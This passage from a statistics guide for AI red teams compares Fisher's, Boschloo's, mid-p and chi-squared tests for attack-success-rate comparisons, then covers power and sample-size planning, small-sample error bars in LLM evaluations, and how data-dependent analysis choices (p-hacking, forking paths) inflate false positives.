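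Fisher's test guarantees an error rate of at most 5%, whereas Pearson's can exceed 5% but is often closer to it. *On the Incorrect Use of Carlisle's Method for Dichotomous Variables* (Tausk, 2022) shows the same trade-off in a larger design, with 100 patients per group and a 5% chance of a "yes" for each patient. When the null hypothesis is true, the p-values of a perfectly accurate test would average 0.5. Pearson's average 0.4997 and Fisher's average 0.67, although Pearson's error rate sometimes exceeds the significance level. Yates's correction gives almost the same distribution of p-values as Fisher's test.

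A team that wants to claim its defence works should care more about Fisher's guarantee, because it doesn't know the true success probability and so can't tell whether Pearson's test is safe in its case.

### Does Fisher's test waste power?

A conservative test rejects true null hypotheses less often than its significance level permits, but it also misses more real differences. Critics of Fisher's test say this loss of power is unnecessary, because a red team doesn't fix the total number of successes in advance. An unconditional test lets the total vary, as it would if the team repeated the experiment. This allows many more possible tables, so the test's false positive rate can get closer to the permitted 5%.

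Yates defended Fisher's approach in a 1984 paper, and Fay and Hunsberger report that most of the statisticians who discussed it agreed with him, including George Barnard, who had invented the unconditional approach in the 1940s. Yates argued that the apparent waste comes from treating 0.05 as a strict boundary. With 7 successes in total, Fisher's p-value can jump from 0.091 to 0.008, so a strict cut-off at 0.05 is in effect a cut-off at 0.008. A team avoids this problem if it reports the p-value of 0.091 itself, rather than only whether the result passed the cut-off.

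In the running example, Boschloo's test, a popular unconditional test, rejects the null hypothesis for a 6–1 split. If the defence is useless and the team gets 7 successes in total, the split will be 6–1 or 7–0, in either direction, 9.1% of the time. Boschloo's test therefore has a 9.1% error rate among experiments with 7 successes. It keeps its overall rate below 5% because the rate is lower for other totals, such as 2.0% for experiments with 6 successes. Someone who thinks the error rate should apply to experiments with the same total as the one at hand will prefer Fisher's test, but someone who cares only about the error rate over all repetitions of the experiment has no reason to give up the extra power of Boschloo's test.

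The second view seems more natural for most red teams, because a team that tests many defences wants to limit how often it approves a useless one. Yates's point that fixing the total loses little information suggests that fixing it is harmless, but not that it is necessary.

Fisher's test is better justified when the team randomly assigns its attacks to the conditions. Suppose it prepares 40 attacks, picks 20 at random to use against the defended model, and finds that 7 of the 40 succeed. If the defence makes no difference to any attack, the same 7 would have succeeded under any assignment. Only their split between the conditions is random, as with the teacups, so the 40 attacks don't need to be equally good. Baas and colleagues criticise Fisher's test in general but make an exception for this kind of inference from random assignment.

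A randomized version of Fisher's test keeps the conditioning and uses the full 5% significance level, but hardly anyone would accept it. If the p-value is the smallest possible one above the significance level, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis at random, with a probability that makes the error rate exactly equal to that level. This is the most powerful one-sided test among those that are at least as likely to reject when there is a real difference as when there is none. Fay and Hunsberger apply it to 1 success in 6 against 7 in 9, at a one-sided level of 0.025. It rejects 70.3% of the time on these data, so two researchers who analyse them have a 41.7% chance of reaching opposite conclusions.

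### Barnard, Boschloo and mid-p

Unconditional tests rank all possible tables from most to least extreme. With 20 runs in each condition, there are 21 × 21 = 441 tables. Because the unknown success probability θ no longer cancels out, the tests calculate a p-value for every possible θ and take the largest, which keeps the type I error rate within its limit.

Boschloo's test ranks the tables by their Fisher p-values. For the running example, the calculation has three steps:

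1. Calculate Fisher's two-sided p-value for each of the 441 tables, and list the tables where it is no larger than the observed 0.091.
2. Choose a value of θ and add up the probabilities of the listed tables. The sum is 1.7% for θ = 10%, 4.6% for θ = 25% and 4.5% for θ = 30%.
3. Repeat this for every θ and take the largest sum, which is 0.046, at a θ of about 25%.

Boschloo's p-value is therefore 0.046, and the team would reject the null hypothesis. In this design, Boschloo's test at the 0.05 level is equivalent to Fisher's test with a cut-off of about 0.09. The cut-off can be this high because the actual error rate of Fisher's test is far below the nominal one. Boschloo proved that his test is uniformly more powerful than Fisher's, and it still keeps the overall error rate at or below the nominal level.

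Barnard's test, which he called CSM (for convexity, symmetry and maximum), builds its ranking one step at a time. It starts with the most extreme table, 20 successes against 0, and its mirror image. Each step adds whichever table next to those already ranked gives the smallest p-value. A table can be added only after all the tables that are more extreme in the same direction. This ranking gives high power on average, but it is slow to compute because each step requires new p-values.

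Some authors and software packages call any unconditional exact test "Barnard's test", so a report has to specify how the test ranked the possible tables. For example, SciPy's *barnard_exact* ranks them by a z statistic, the difference between the two rates divided by its estimated standard error. With the default settings, the square of this statistic is Pearson's X², so the test uses the same ranking as Pearson's test but replaces the chi-squared approximation with an exact calculation. With these settings, the p-value for the running example is 0.049.

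The way a test ranks tables can greatly affect its power. Fay and Hunsberger compare tests for 20 runs per condition and true success rates of 40% and 80%, at a one-sided level of 0.025. Ranking tables by a one-sided version of Fisher's mid-p value gives 73% power, while ranking them by the observed ratio of the two rates gives almost no power.

With an unconditional test, adding one observation can also raise the p-value above 0.05 whether that observation is a success or a failure. In another of Fay and Hunsberger's examples, comparing 5 successes in 9 with 7 in 7 gives a p-value of 0.0496. One more observation in the second group raises it to 0.0510 if it is a success and to 0.172 if it is a failure.

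The mid-p value is much simpler. It adds half the probability of the observed table to the full probability of the more extreme ones. For 6 against 1, the one-sided mid-p value is 0.0042 + 0.0416/2 = 0.0249, and doubling it gives a two-sided value of 0.0499. Software may instead halve only the observed table's probability and count its mirror image in full, which gives 0.071.

| Test | p-value for 6/20 against 1/20 | Guaranteed error limit? |
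|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.037 | No |
| N − 1 | 0.040 | No |
| Boschloo | 0.046 | Yes |
| Unconditional exact test with pooled z | 0.049 | Yes |
| Mid-p (doubled) | 0.0499 | No |
| Fisher | 0.091 | Yes |
| Yates | 0.096 | No |

The mid-p value doesn't guarantee a limit on the error rate, but tests that use it rarely exceed the limit by much. With 20 runs per condition, the doubled version rejects the same tables as Boschloo's test at the 0.05 level, so it stays within the limit too. Fay and Hunsberger cite a study by Hirji, Tan and Elashoff of 3,125 combinations of sample size and success probability. Mid-p tests at the 5% level had an actual error rate of 5% or less in typically 90–95% of those combinations.

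### What do statisticians recommend?

*Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, by Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, concludes that the traditional Fisher's exact test "should practically never be used" and recommends unconditional tests or the mid-p value instead. In one of its examples, which compares 1 event in 34 with 7 in 34, Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.054, while the doubled mid-p value is 0.030 and Pearson's chi-squared p-value is 0.024.

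Campbell (2007) compared the type I error rates of seven two-sided tests in *Chi-Squared and Fisher-Irwin Tests of Two-by-Two Tables with Small Sample Recommendations*. He recommended the Fisher-Irwin test only when an expected count is below 1, and the N − 1 chi-squared test otherwise. By this rule, the team would use the N − 1 test for the running example (p = 0.040) and the Fisher-Irwin test for 2 in 10 against 2 in 100 (p = 0.041), where the smallest expected count is 0.36.

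Campbell's rule has more power than Cochran's, but it accepts error rates that are sometimes a little above 5%. Fay and Hunsberger put more weight on guaranteeing that the error rate stays within its limit. They recommend Fisher's one-sided tests for fast calculations, an unconditional exact test for more power, and the mid-p value only if a strict error limit isn't essential. They and Campbell therefore disagree mostly about how much it matters if the error rate occasionally exceeds the limit. None of these authors recommends Fisher's test as the most powerful option.

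Baas and colleagues measured how much power Fisher's test loses. They also built a new test by treating the choice of which tables to reject as a knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. The items are the possible tables. The value of a table is what it adds to average power, and its weight is what it adds to the type I error rate. A computer then finds the most valuable set that keeps the error rate within its limit for every θ. The following power figures are for one-sided tests at the 2.5% level when one condition has a success rate of only 1%, as a well-defended model might:

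| Runs per condition | True success rates | Fisher | Exact test based on mid-p | Exact test based on pooled z | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% and 51% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 1% and 27% | 66% | 77% | 84% | 80% |
| 50 | 1% and 15% | 64% | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| 150 | 1% and 7% | 70% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The two middle tests rank the tables by mid-p and pooled z, and both keep the error rate within its limit. They take the largest p-value over a confidence interval for the shared success probability θ, then add a small amount to cover the chance that the interval misses the true value.

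These examples somewhat overstate the knapsack test's usual advantage, because the researchers chose success rates at which it has at least 80% power. Averaged over all pairs of success rates, its power exceeds that of Fisher's test by 9.8 percentage points with 10 runs per condition and by 1.1 points with 150. The largest gain they highlight, 35 points, comes from an unbalanced experiment with 4 observations in one group and 16 in the other. Fisher's test was never more powerful than the knapsack test in their comparisons, and they advise against routinely using Fisher's test in small samples.

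The older exact tests achieve most of the knapsack method's gain, usually coming within a few points of it, and are much faster. For 300 observations in total, the knapsack test takes around two hours to compute, although the result can be reused for any experiment of the same size. Its decisions can also depend on the optimisation software's settings.

### Small samples in language-model evaluations

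AI researchers often report error bars based on the central limit theorem instead of running hypothesis tests. The theorem is that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal, so these error bars, like Pearson's test, rely on an approximation that can be poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such error bars are unreliable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

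The usual 95% interval for a single success rate p̂ from n runs is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ (1 − p̂) / n)

If a defended model withstands all 20 attacks, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if the team had proved the defence perfect. With 1 success in 20, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates.

Bowyer and colleagues tested such intervals on simulated data with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 datasets of each size for every rate, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. For a single model with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the percentage was lower with fewer questions. Intervals for the difference between two models also contained the true value far less often than intended when samples were small. Intervals based on Fisher's test contained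 it at least as often as intended, as they are guaranteed to, but were wider than necessary.

As an alternative, the researchers recommend a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior distribution for each success rate and updates it with the data. They use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated (posterior) distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), a standard distribution for probabilities. In the running example, this is Beta(7, 15) without the defence and Beta(2, 20) with it. If a few lines of code draw thousands of pairs of rates from these distributions, the undefended rate is higher in about 97.8% of the pairs.

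The posterior probability that the defended model is more vulnerable is closer to what most people want to know than a p-value, but it depends on the prior. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham showing that Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, which assume that one model almost always succeeds and the other almost always fails. In the running example, these priors push the undefended rate towards 0% and the defended rate towards 100%, the opposite of what the team observed. The posterior probability is then 4.57%, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value. With uniform priors, it is 2.2%.

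It is still unclear from the simulations which prior a red team should use. In the main experiments, the researchers drew the true success rates from the uniform distribution that their Bayesian method assumes, which guarantees that its intervals are right on average. They also tried rates that didn't match the prior, and the Bayesian intervals generally did at least as well as the standard ones. But a uniform prior gives a 50% chance that attacks succeed more than half the time, which is hard to believe of a model that has already withstood hundreds of attacks. A team with such a model could use a more realistic prior, but would have to justify it to readers who may suspect the team of choosing it to get the result it wanted.

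### A decision rule for red teams

Fisher's test is a better choice than a chi-squared test if a false positive would be costly and the team expects few successes or has very different numbers of runs in the two conditions. That describes many comparisons of attack success rates. But Boschloo's test gives the same error limit with more power, so a team that can run it should usually prefer it. A reasonable rule is:

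- **To support a claim that a defence works**, use Boschloo's test. R and SciPy both include it.
- **If the team randomly divided a fixed set of attacks between the conditions**, or needs a calculation that readers can easily check, use Fisher's test.
- **To screen many defences before a proper test**, use the mid-p value. An occasional extra false positive costs little if a second experiment will catch it.
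- **If every expected count is well above 5 and the conditions have similar numbers of runs**, the N − 1 chi-squared test is fine, but an exact test is just as easy to run.

If the same attacks are run under both conditions, the results come in pairs and none of these tests is suitable.

The team has to apply the rule before it sees the results. Expected counts depend on the total number of successes, which it doesn't know yet, so it should calculate them from the success rates it anticipates or commit to an exact test. In the running example, five of the seven tests compared give a p-value below 0.05. A team that planned to use Fisher's test and got 0.091 cannot then switch to Boschloo's test to get 0.046.

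## How many attack runs does the test need?

Before collecting data, a team has to choose the number of runs as well as the test. With too few runs, even a perfect defence can't produce a significant result. With somewhat more runs, the test can detect a perfect defence but will usually miss a good but imperfect one.

### The smallest possible p-value

The test gives its smallest possible p-value when every attack on the undefended model succeeds and every attack on the defended model fails. With n runs per condition, this two-sided p-value is 2 / C(2n, n), which is 2/20 = 0.10 for three runs, 2/70 = 0.029 for four and 2/252 = 0.008 for five. A team with three runs per condition therefore can't get a p-value below 0.05.

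Fisher (1956), in *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea*, makes the same point about the number of cups. With three cups of each kind, a guesser gets them all right one time in 20, so the experiment is useless to anyone who ignores results that chance produces that often. With six of each kind, the taster can mix up one pair and still pass, because a guesser does at least that well only 37 times in 924, or 4% of the time.

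Attacks rarely succeed every time, so in practice the limit usually comes from the total number of successes. The p-value is smallest when all of them fall in one condition:

| Runs per condition | 4 against 0 | 5 against 0 | 6 against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| 50 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.027 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 0.059 | 0.029 |

Five successes against none become weaker evidence as the team adds runs. With 10 runs per condition, the first success uses up one of the 10 undefended runs. If the defence does nothing, the second success then has a 9 in 19 chance of falling in the same condition, the third 8 in 18, and so on. With thousands of runs, each of these chances is close to one half, so the p-value approaches the probability of five heads or five tails in a row, which is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. The difference in ASR also shrinks, from 50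 percentage points with 10 runs per condition to 10 points with 50.

More runs normally bring more successes too, so this is no reason to stop at 10. But some published comparisons had too few successes to reach significance. In the image-rendering study, successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 3 in 56 to none. Treating the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.24, and no split of three successes between two conditions with the same number of runs gives a p-value below 0.10.

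A team that tests many defences can use this limit when it corrects for multiple tests. The Bonferroni correction, the usual safeguard against false positives, divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains an improvement by the statistician Robert Tarone. A comparison whose smallest possible p-value is above the cut-off can't produce a false positive, so the team doesn't have to count it. Suppose a team tests ten defences with 20 runs per condition, and four comparisons have 7 successes in total while the other six have at most 6. The smallest possible p-value is 0.008 with 7 successes and at least 0.020 with 6 or fewer. The team can divide 0.05 by four and use a cut-off of 0.0125. Dividing by ten would give a cut-off of 0.005, which none of the comparisons could reach.

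### When no attack succeeds

If both conditions have the same number of runs and the defence stops every attack, a significant result requires at least four successes on the undefended model with four or five runs per condition, five with 6 to 24, and six with 25 or more. Six are enough for any larger number of runs, because the p-value can't exceed 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031.

To have an 80% chance of getting six successes, the team needs enough runs to expect about eight. This takes roughly 27 runs per condition if the undefended ASR is 30%, but 400 if it is 2%. With only 20 runs and an ASR of 2%, no attack on the undefended model succeeds in 67% of experiments. If no attack on the defended model succeeds either, only one table is possible and the p-value is 1.

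An attack can fail in all 20 runs and still have a true success probability above zero. If that probability were 13.9%, all 20 runs would fail 5% of the time, because 0.861²⁰ = 0.05, so 13.9% is the 95% upper limit. With no successes in n runs, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. For Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios without a successful attack, the limit is 2.3% if the scenarios count as independent runs.

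A count of zero also makes some measures of the defence's effect useless. The estimated odds ratio for 5 successes against 0 is infinite. Fay and Hunsberger note that the ratio of two success rates is undefined if both are zero, while the difference between them is always defined. For a result such as 5 in 20 against 0 in 20, the clearest summary is the difference of 25 percentage points together with the counts.

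### How to calculate power

Suppose the attacks' true success rate is 30% without the defence and 10% with it. To find the power of an experiment with 20 runs per condition, the team lists the tables for which Fisher's test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level and adds up their probabilities under the assumed rates.

| Successes with defence | Successes without defence needed to reject | Probability of the defended count | Probability of enough undefended successes | Product |
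|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 or more | 12.2% | 76.2% | 9.3% |
| 1 | 7 or more | 27.0% | 39.2% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 9 or more | 28.5% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 10 or more | 19.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 11 or more | 9.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The products add up to 24.2%, and the remaining tables contribute almost nothing. About three in four experiments on a defence that prevents two thirds of successful attacks would therefore fail to reach significance. If the true rates are 30% and 5%, as observed in the running example, the power is still only about 45%.

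Software computes power with the same sum. R Documentation's *power2x2* describes a function that by default follows the central version of Fisher's test and counts only rejections in the right direction. R's companion function for sample size recalculates the power until it finds the smallest number of runs that reaches the target. For Fisher's test, Stata's *power twoproportions* also computes power directly but not sample size, because the possible results are discrete and no simple formula gives the number of runs.

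For 30% against 10%, 70 runs per condition give about 81% power. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which accepts a one in five chance of missing the difference. R's function also offers a quick approximation, which is useful as a starting point. If p₁ and p₂ are the assumed rates and p̄ is their average, the first step is

m = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

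where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided level of 0.05 and 0.84 to 80% power. A correction for the discreteness of the counts then gives the number of runs per condition:

n = (m/4) × [1 + √(1 + 4 / (m |p₁ − p₂|))]²

| Assumed true rates | Approximate runs per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 30% and 5% | 43 |
| 60% and 30% | 49 |
| 30% and 10% | 72 |
| 15% and 5% | 160 |
| 30% and 20% | 313 |
| 5% and 1% | 333 |
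| 10% and 5% | 474 |

The rates of 60% and 30% come from AISI's tests of two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, with 10 attempts each. The older version succeeded 3 times, so the newer one would have needed 9 successes for a significant difference.

These numbers are for Fisher's test, and a more powerful exact test needs somewhat fewer runs. The calculations also treat the runs as independent, so 72 attempts that repeat the same few prompts may give only as much information as far fewer independent runs.

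### Why one more run can lower the power

Power generally rises with the number of runs, but an extra run can lower it. Fay and Hunsberger give an example with a one-sided Fisher's test at the 0.025 level. With four observations in each group, the test rejects only if the first group has four successes and the second has none. If the true success probabilities are 90% and 10%, that result has a probability of 0.9⁴ × 0.9⁴, or 43%. With a fifth observation in the second group, the test still rejects only if the first group has four successes and the second has none. That result now depends on nine observations instead of eight, so the power falls to 39%.

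The central two-sided test at the 0.05 level behaves the same way. R's default Fisher-Irwin version does not here, because it also rejects for 4 of 4 against 1 of 5 and for 3 of 4 against 0 of 5.

Adding runs can lower the power even when the groups are the same size. Suppose the undefended ASR is 30% and the defence blocks every attack. With 24 runs per condition, five successes against none are just significant (p = 0.0496), and the power is 88.9%. With 25 runs per condition, the same split gives p = 0.0502, so the team needs a sixth success and the power drops to 80.7%.

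More powerful tests have such drops too. For true rates of 40% and 90%, Fay and Hunsberger report that the power of one unconditional test falls from 61.9% to 53.7% when the second group grows from 7 to 8 and the first stays at 9. So it is worth calculating the power for a few nearby numbers of runs before choosing one.

### When one condition is cheaper

For a fixed total number of runs, an equal split between the two groups is usually close to the best choice. Fisher noted that a guesser would sort eight cups of tea perfectly one time in 70 if they were split four and four, but one time in 56 if they were split five and three. The same perfect score is therefore less convincing when the split is unequal.

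Costs can change the answer. Suppose the defence calls several extra models, so a defended run costs four times as much as an undefended one. The variance of the difference between the two ASRs is

p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂

If the two numerators are similar, the team gets the lowest variance for its budget when n₁/n₂ is the square root of the cost ratio, which here means two undefended runs for each defended one. The gain is modest, though, since the price of 20 runs in each condition would cover 32 undefended and 17 defended runs, which is about as precise as 22 in each.

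If extra runs in one condition are nearly free, the team should add some, though not without limit. Take the perfect defence and the undefended ASR of 30% again, with the central version of Fisher's test:

| Undefended runs | Defended runs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 76% |
| 40 | 20 | 89% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% |
| 30 | 30 | 92% |
| 40 | 40 | 99% |

Each additional undefended run then helps less. If the variances are similar, 20 defended runs and 40 undefended runs are about as good as 27 runs in each condition, and 20 defended and 80 undefended are about as good as 32 in each. Even an unlimited number of undefended runs would be only as good as 40 runs in each condition. Stata's *Power analysis for contingency tables* shows a similar pattern for medical studies that match each patient with one or more healthy people. Power increases substantially from one match per patient to two, and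 less after that.

### Which difference is worth detecting?

The number of runs depends mostly on the difference the team wants to detect, which it has to choose on non-statistical grounds. Baas and colleagues write that in clinical trials, experts often agree on the smallest effect that matters to patients, while the success rate without the new treatment is uncertain. A red team can start from the decision it has to make. If a filter delays every reply, the company might want it only if it cuts the ASR from 30% to 10% or less. The team then plans for 72 runs per condition and accepts that it will often miss a smaller improvement. If the filter has no drawbacks, a drop from 30% to 20% may be worth having, but detecting it takes more than 300 runs per condition.

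The undefended rate matters as much as the size of the improvement. If the undefended rate is 15% instead of 30%, testing a defence that prevents two thirds of successful attacks takes 160 runs instead of 72. The team could run a small pilot on the undefended model, and should then plan for a rate somewhat below the pilot's estimate. Stronger attacks raise the undefended rate and so reduce the number of runs needed, but the result then applies only to those attacks.

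Twenty runs per condition is small by medical standards. Among registered trials that used Fisher's test, Baas and colleagues found a median of 128 participants, or 64 per group if the groups were equal. If a red team can't do that many runs, it should calculate what it can detect with the runs it has. For some comparisons, the test could detect only a near-perfect defence, and the team may prefer to use its experts' time elsewhere.

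### Why small experiments exaggerate

Low power also distorts significant results. With 20 runs per condition, the smallest significant difference is 5 successes against 0, or 25 percentage points. If the true rates are 30% and 10%, the true difference is 20 points, so every significant result in favour of the defence overstates its effect. The average difference among those results is 35 points, compared with 22 points when there are 70 runs per condition.

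The average over all experiments is still 20 points, because the non-significant results are too low on average. Selecting only the significant results causes the exaggeration, so a reader who sees only successful defences will overestimate how well they work.

An overestimated drop in attack success can also make the next experiment too small. Suppose a team sees the rate fall from 40% to 5% and plans its follow-up around that 35-point drop. It would calculate that 27 runs per condition are enough, but if the true rates are 30% and 10%, it needs 72. With only 27, the follow-up will probably not find a significant difference, and the team may wrongly conclude that the defence has stopped working.

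## Why choose the test before collecting the data?

The team in the running example can get a p-value below 0.05 from the same data by switching from Fisher's test to a chi-squared test, which gives 0.037. The chi-squared test is legitimate and the calculation would be correct, but the 5% limit on false positives assumes that the team would have analysed the data the same way whatever the result.

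Suppose the defence does nothing and the team gets 7 successes in total. If the team always uses Fisher's test, it gets a false positive 0.8% of the time. If it turns to the chi-squared test whenever Fisher's result isn't significant, it also rejects the null hypothesis for a 6–1 split, and the rate rises to 9.1%. That rate applies even if the team gets a 7–0 split and never runs the chi-squared test, because it would have run that test if the data had been different.

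P-hacking is choosing data, outcomes or analyses because they give a small p-value. To prevent it, a team can pre-specify its analysis, which means choosing it before seeing the outcome data. If the team also puts the plan in a time-stamped document that others can check, the analysis is pre-registered.

The more analyses a team is willing to try, the more likely it is to get a false positive. If five tests are independent and each has an actual error rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten tests, it is 40%. Fisher's test is conservative, so its actual error rate may be only 2.5%, in which case the chance with five independent tests is 12%.

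Different tests of the same runs usually agree, so trying several raises the false positive rate less than trying as many independent tests would. With 20 runs per condition, the chi-squared test rejects every table that Fisher's test rejects, so a team that tries both and reports a significant result from either has the chi-squared test's higher false positive rate. When the conditions have unequal numbers of runs, trying both can push that rate well above 5%. Choices that change the counts can raise it more than switching tests does.

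### Seven ways to get below 0.05

Each row after the first in this table differs from the planned analysis by one decision that the team could defend:

| Decision | Without defence | With defence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned analysis | 6/20 | 1/20 | 0.091 |
| Add one run per condition | 7/21 | 1/21 | 0.045 |
| Drop one failed run | 6/19 | 1/20 | 0.044 |
| Use a more lenient judge | 7/20 | 1/20 | 0.044 |
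| Use a stricter judge | 6/20 | 0/20 | 0.020 |
| Count only role-play attacks | 5/10 | 0/10 | 0.033 |
| Switch to a chi-squared test | 6/20 | 1/20 | 0.037 |
| Switch to a one-sided test | 6/20 | 1/20 | 0.046 |

Adding runs until the result is significant can produce a false positive, even though more data are normally better. Suppose the team adds one run to each condition at a time. If the next undefended attack succeeds and the next defended one fails, the p-value is already 0.045. It would also be below 0.05 if the first new success came in any of the first six added pairs, as long as it was on the undefended model and the defended attack in the same pair failed. If the defence has no effect and every attack has a 17.5% chance of success, the team has about a 41% chance of getting a significant result this way. It could then report 7 successes in 21 runs against 1 in 21 as if it had planned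 21 runs from the start.

A team can have good reasons to drop a run, such as a crashed server or an attacker who misread the instructions. But if the team looks for such reasons only among the failed attacks on the undefended model, it raises that model's ASR. Dropping just one of those failures lowers the Fisher-Irwin p-value to 0.044, because the numbers of runs are then unequal. The reverse table, with 1 success without the defence and 6 with it, becomes slightly more probable than the observed table, so the Fisher-Irwin version no longer counts it. The central version gives 0.077. If the team drops one failed run from each condition, the p-value is 0.090, almost the same as before.

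The team could make the result significant by making the judge either more lenient or stricter. A more lenient judge might count a borderline response from the undefended model as a success, and a stricter one might reject the only successful attack on the defended model. The team could justify either change by reading that one response and explaining why the first verdict was wrong. It would have to re-read all 40 responses, without knowing which condition each came from, to also find errors whose correction would weaken the result.

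The role-play row assumes that half of the attacks in each condition used role-play, and that these produced 5 of the 6 successes without the defence but not the single success with it. The team could argue that the defence was mainly designed for such attacks. If most of the successes had come from translated requests instead, the team could probably have found an equally good reason to focus on those.

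### How many false positives does this cause?

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) reports an experiment that demonstrates the problem. Twenty students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then gave their birth dates. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, the paper found that students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's date of birth, but the data were real and the test was standard.

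The researchers then revealed that they had tested 34 students with three songs and left one song out of the report. They had asked about a dozen other questions, including the participants' political orientation and their mothers' ages, any of which could have served as an outcome or an adjustment. They had also analysed the data after every ten or so participants without deciding in advance when to stop. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was 0.33.

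To measure the effect of such choices, they simulated experiments in which the null hypothesis was true. Each experiment began with two conditions of 20 observations, or three in one scenario, drawn from a normal distribution. For each scenario, the researchers generated 15,000 samples and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 0.05 level. The red-team equivalents in this table are only rough:

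| Choice in the simulation | Red-team equivalent | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test is not significant | Add 10 runs per condition | 7.7% |
| Use either of two correlated outcomes, or their average | Use either of two judges, or combine them | 9.5% |
| Adjust for gender or not, or test whether the effect depends on it | Do the same with the type of attack | 11.7% |
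| Run three conditions and drop one or none | Test several settings of a defence and report the best comparison | 12.6% |
| All four | All four | 60.7% |

With all four choices available, a researcher is more likely than not to find an effect that doesn't exist. Frequent checks also produce more false positives than the first row shows. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests after each additional one and stops at significance or at 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time. Starting with 20 and testing after every 10 more reduces this to 11.5%. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data based on interim results.

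These simulations mostly used t-tests, which have an actual error rate of 5% on such data. The error rate of Fisher's test usually starts well below 5%, so the same choices should produce fewer false positives with small counts. But a team can't rely on that margin, because its size depends on the unknown true ASR and the team can't tell when its choices have pushed the error rate above 5%.

### Nobody has to be fishing

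A researcher who runs only one test can still get an invalid p-value if different data would have led them to analyze the data differently. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, write the result of an analysis as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about exclusions, coding and comparisons. Pre-registration fixes φ. Without it, the result is often T(y; φ(y)), because the choices depend on the data. Gelman and Loken argue that the term "p-hacking" misleads honest researchers because it suggests running test after test until one works, so researchers who ran only one test conclude that they have no problem.

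One of Gelman and Loken's examples comes from two papers published in the same psychology journal in 2013. Both compared women at their most fertile with women at other times in the menstrual cycle, and both found significant differences. The first defined the fertile period as days 6 to 14 and compared it with all other days. The second used days 7 to 14 and compared them with days 17 to 25. The first team said that its definition was standard practice in the field. Gelman and Loken accept that nobody was fishing for a significant result, but point out that if the early days of the cycle had spoiled the pattern, the first team could have left those days out, as the second paper did, and truthfully said that it was following the literature.

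A p-value depends on results that didn't happen, and so on how the researchers would have analysed them. This is why it can be fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran. Gelman adds in a blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), that it makes little difference whether the choice concerns the test or the preparation of the data. For a red team, choosing which runs to exclude after seeing the results is as much a problem as choosing the test after seeing them.

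A researcher could also reply that a paper should report what the data show, including results nobody expected. Gelman and Loken are sympathetic to this, but the researcher must then give up the claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The red team can still report that 5 of its 10 role-play attacks succeeded without the defence and none with it, but it can't attach a p-value of 0.033 to the comparison and expect readers to take it at face value.

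### Cheap runs make it easier

Psychologists have to recruit and pay participants, which limits how many versions of an experiment they can try. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI models combine two risks: running another version takes seconds and costs cents, and researchers have a huge number of reasonable versions to choose from. Conventional AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun too, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave less room for choice.

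Her catalogue contains about 30 such choices, and many apply to red teaming. A team can reword a prompt, switch to another version of the model, retry failed requests, decide whether a refusal counts as a failure or as missing data, or give one condition a larger token budget. Five decisions with three options each give 243 versions of the experiment, and a published report usually describes only one.

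Vaccaro demonstrates the range of possible results with anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She tested whether language models do the same, using every combination of:

- nine models from three families;
- three system prompts;
- three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer;
- three ways to present the anchor;
- five estimation questions;
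- two rules for outliers.

That makes 2,430 specifications. She calculated an anchoring index for each, where 0 means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all show human-like anchoring and present their agreement as a robustness check, even though most of the other specifications would give different results.

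However, part of the variation in results probably reflects real differences, because some models may be more prone to anchoring than others and some questions may produce more of it. The range of results therefore isn't a false-positive rate. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring. The demonstration shows that a researcher who reports one specification can reach almost any conclusion, and that readers can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

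### Attacks that worked once

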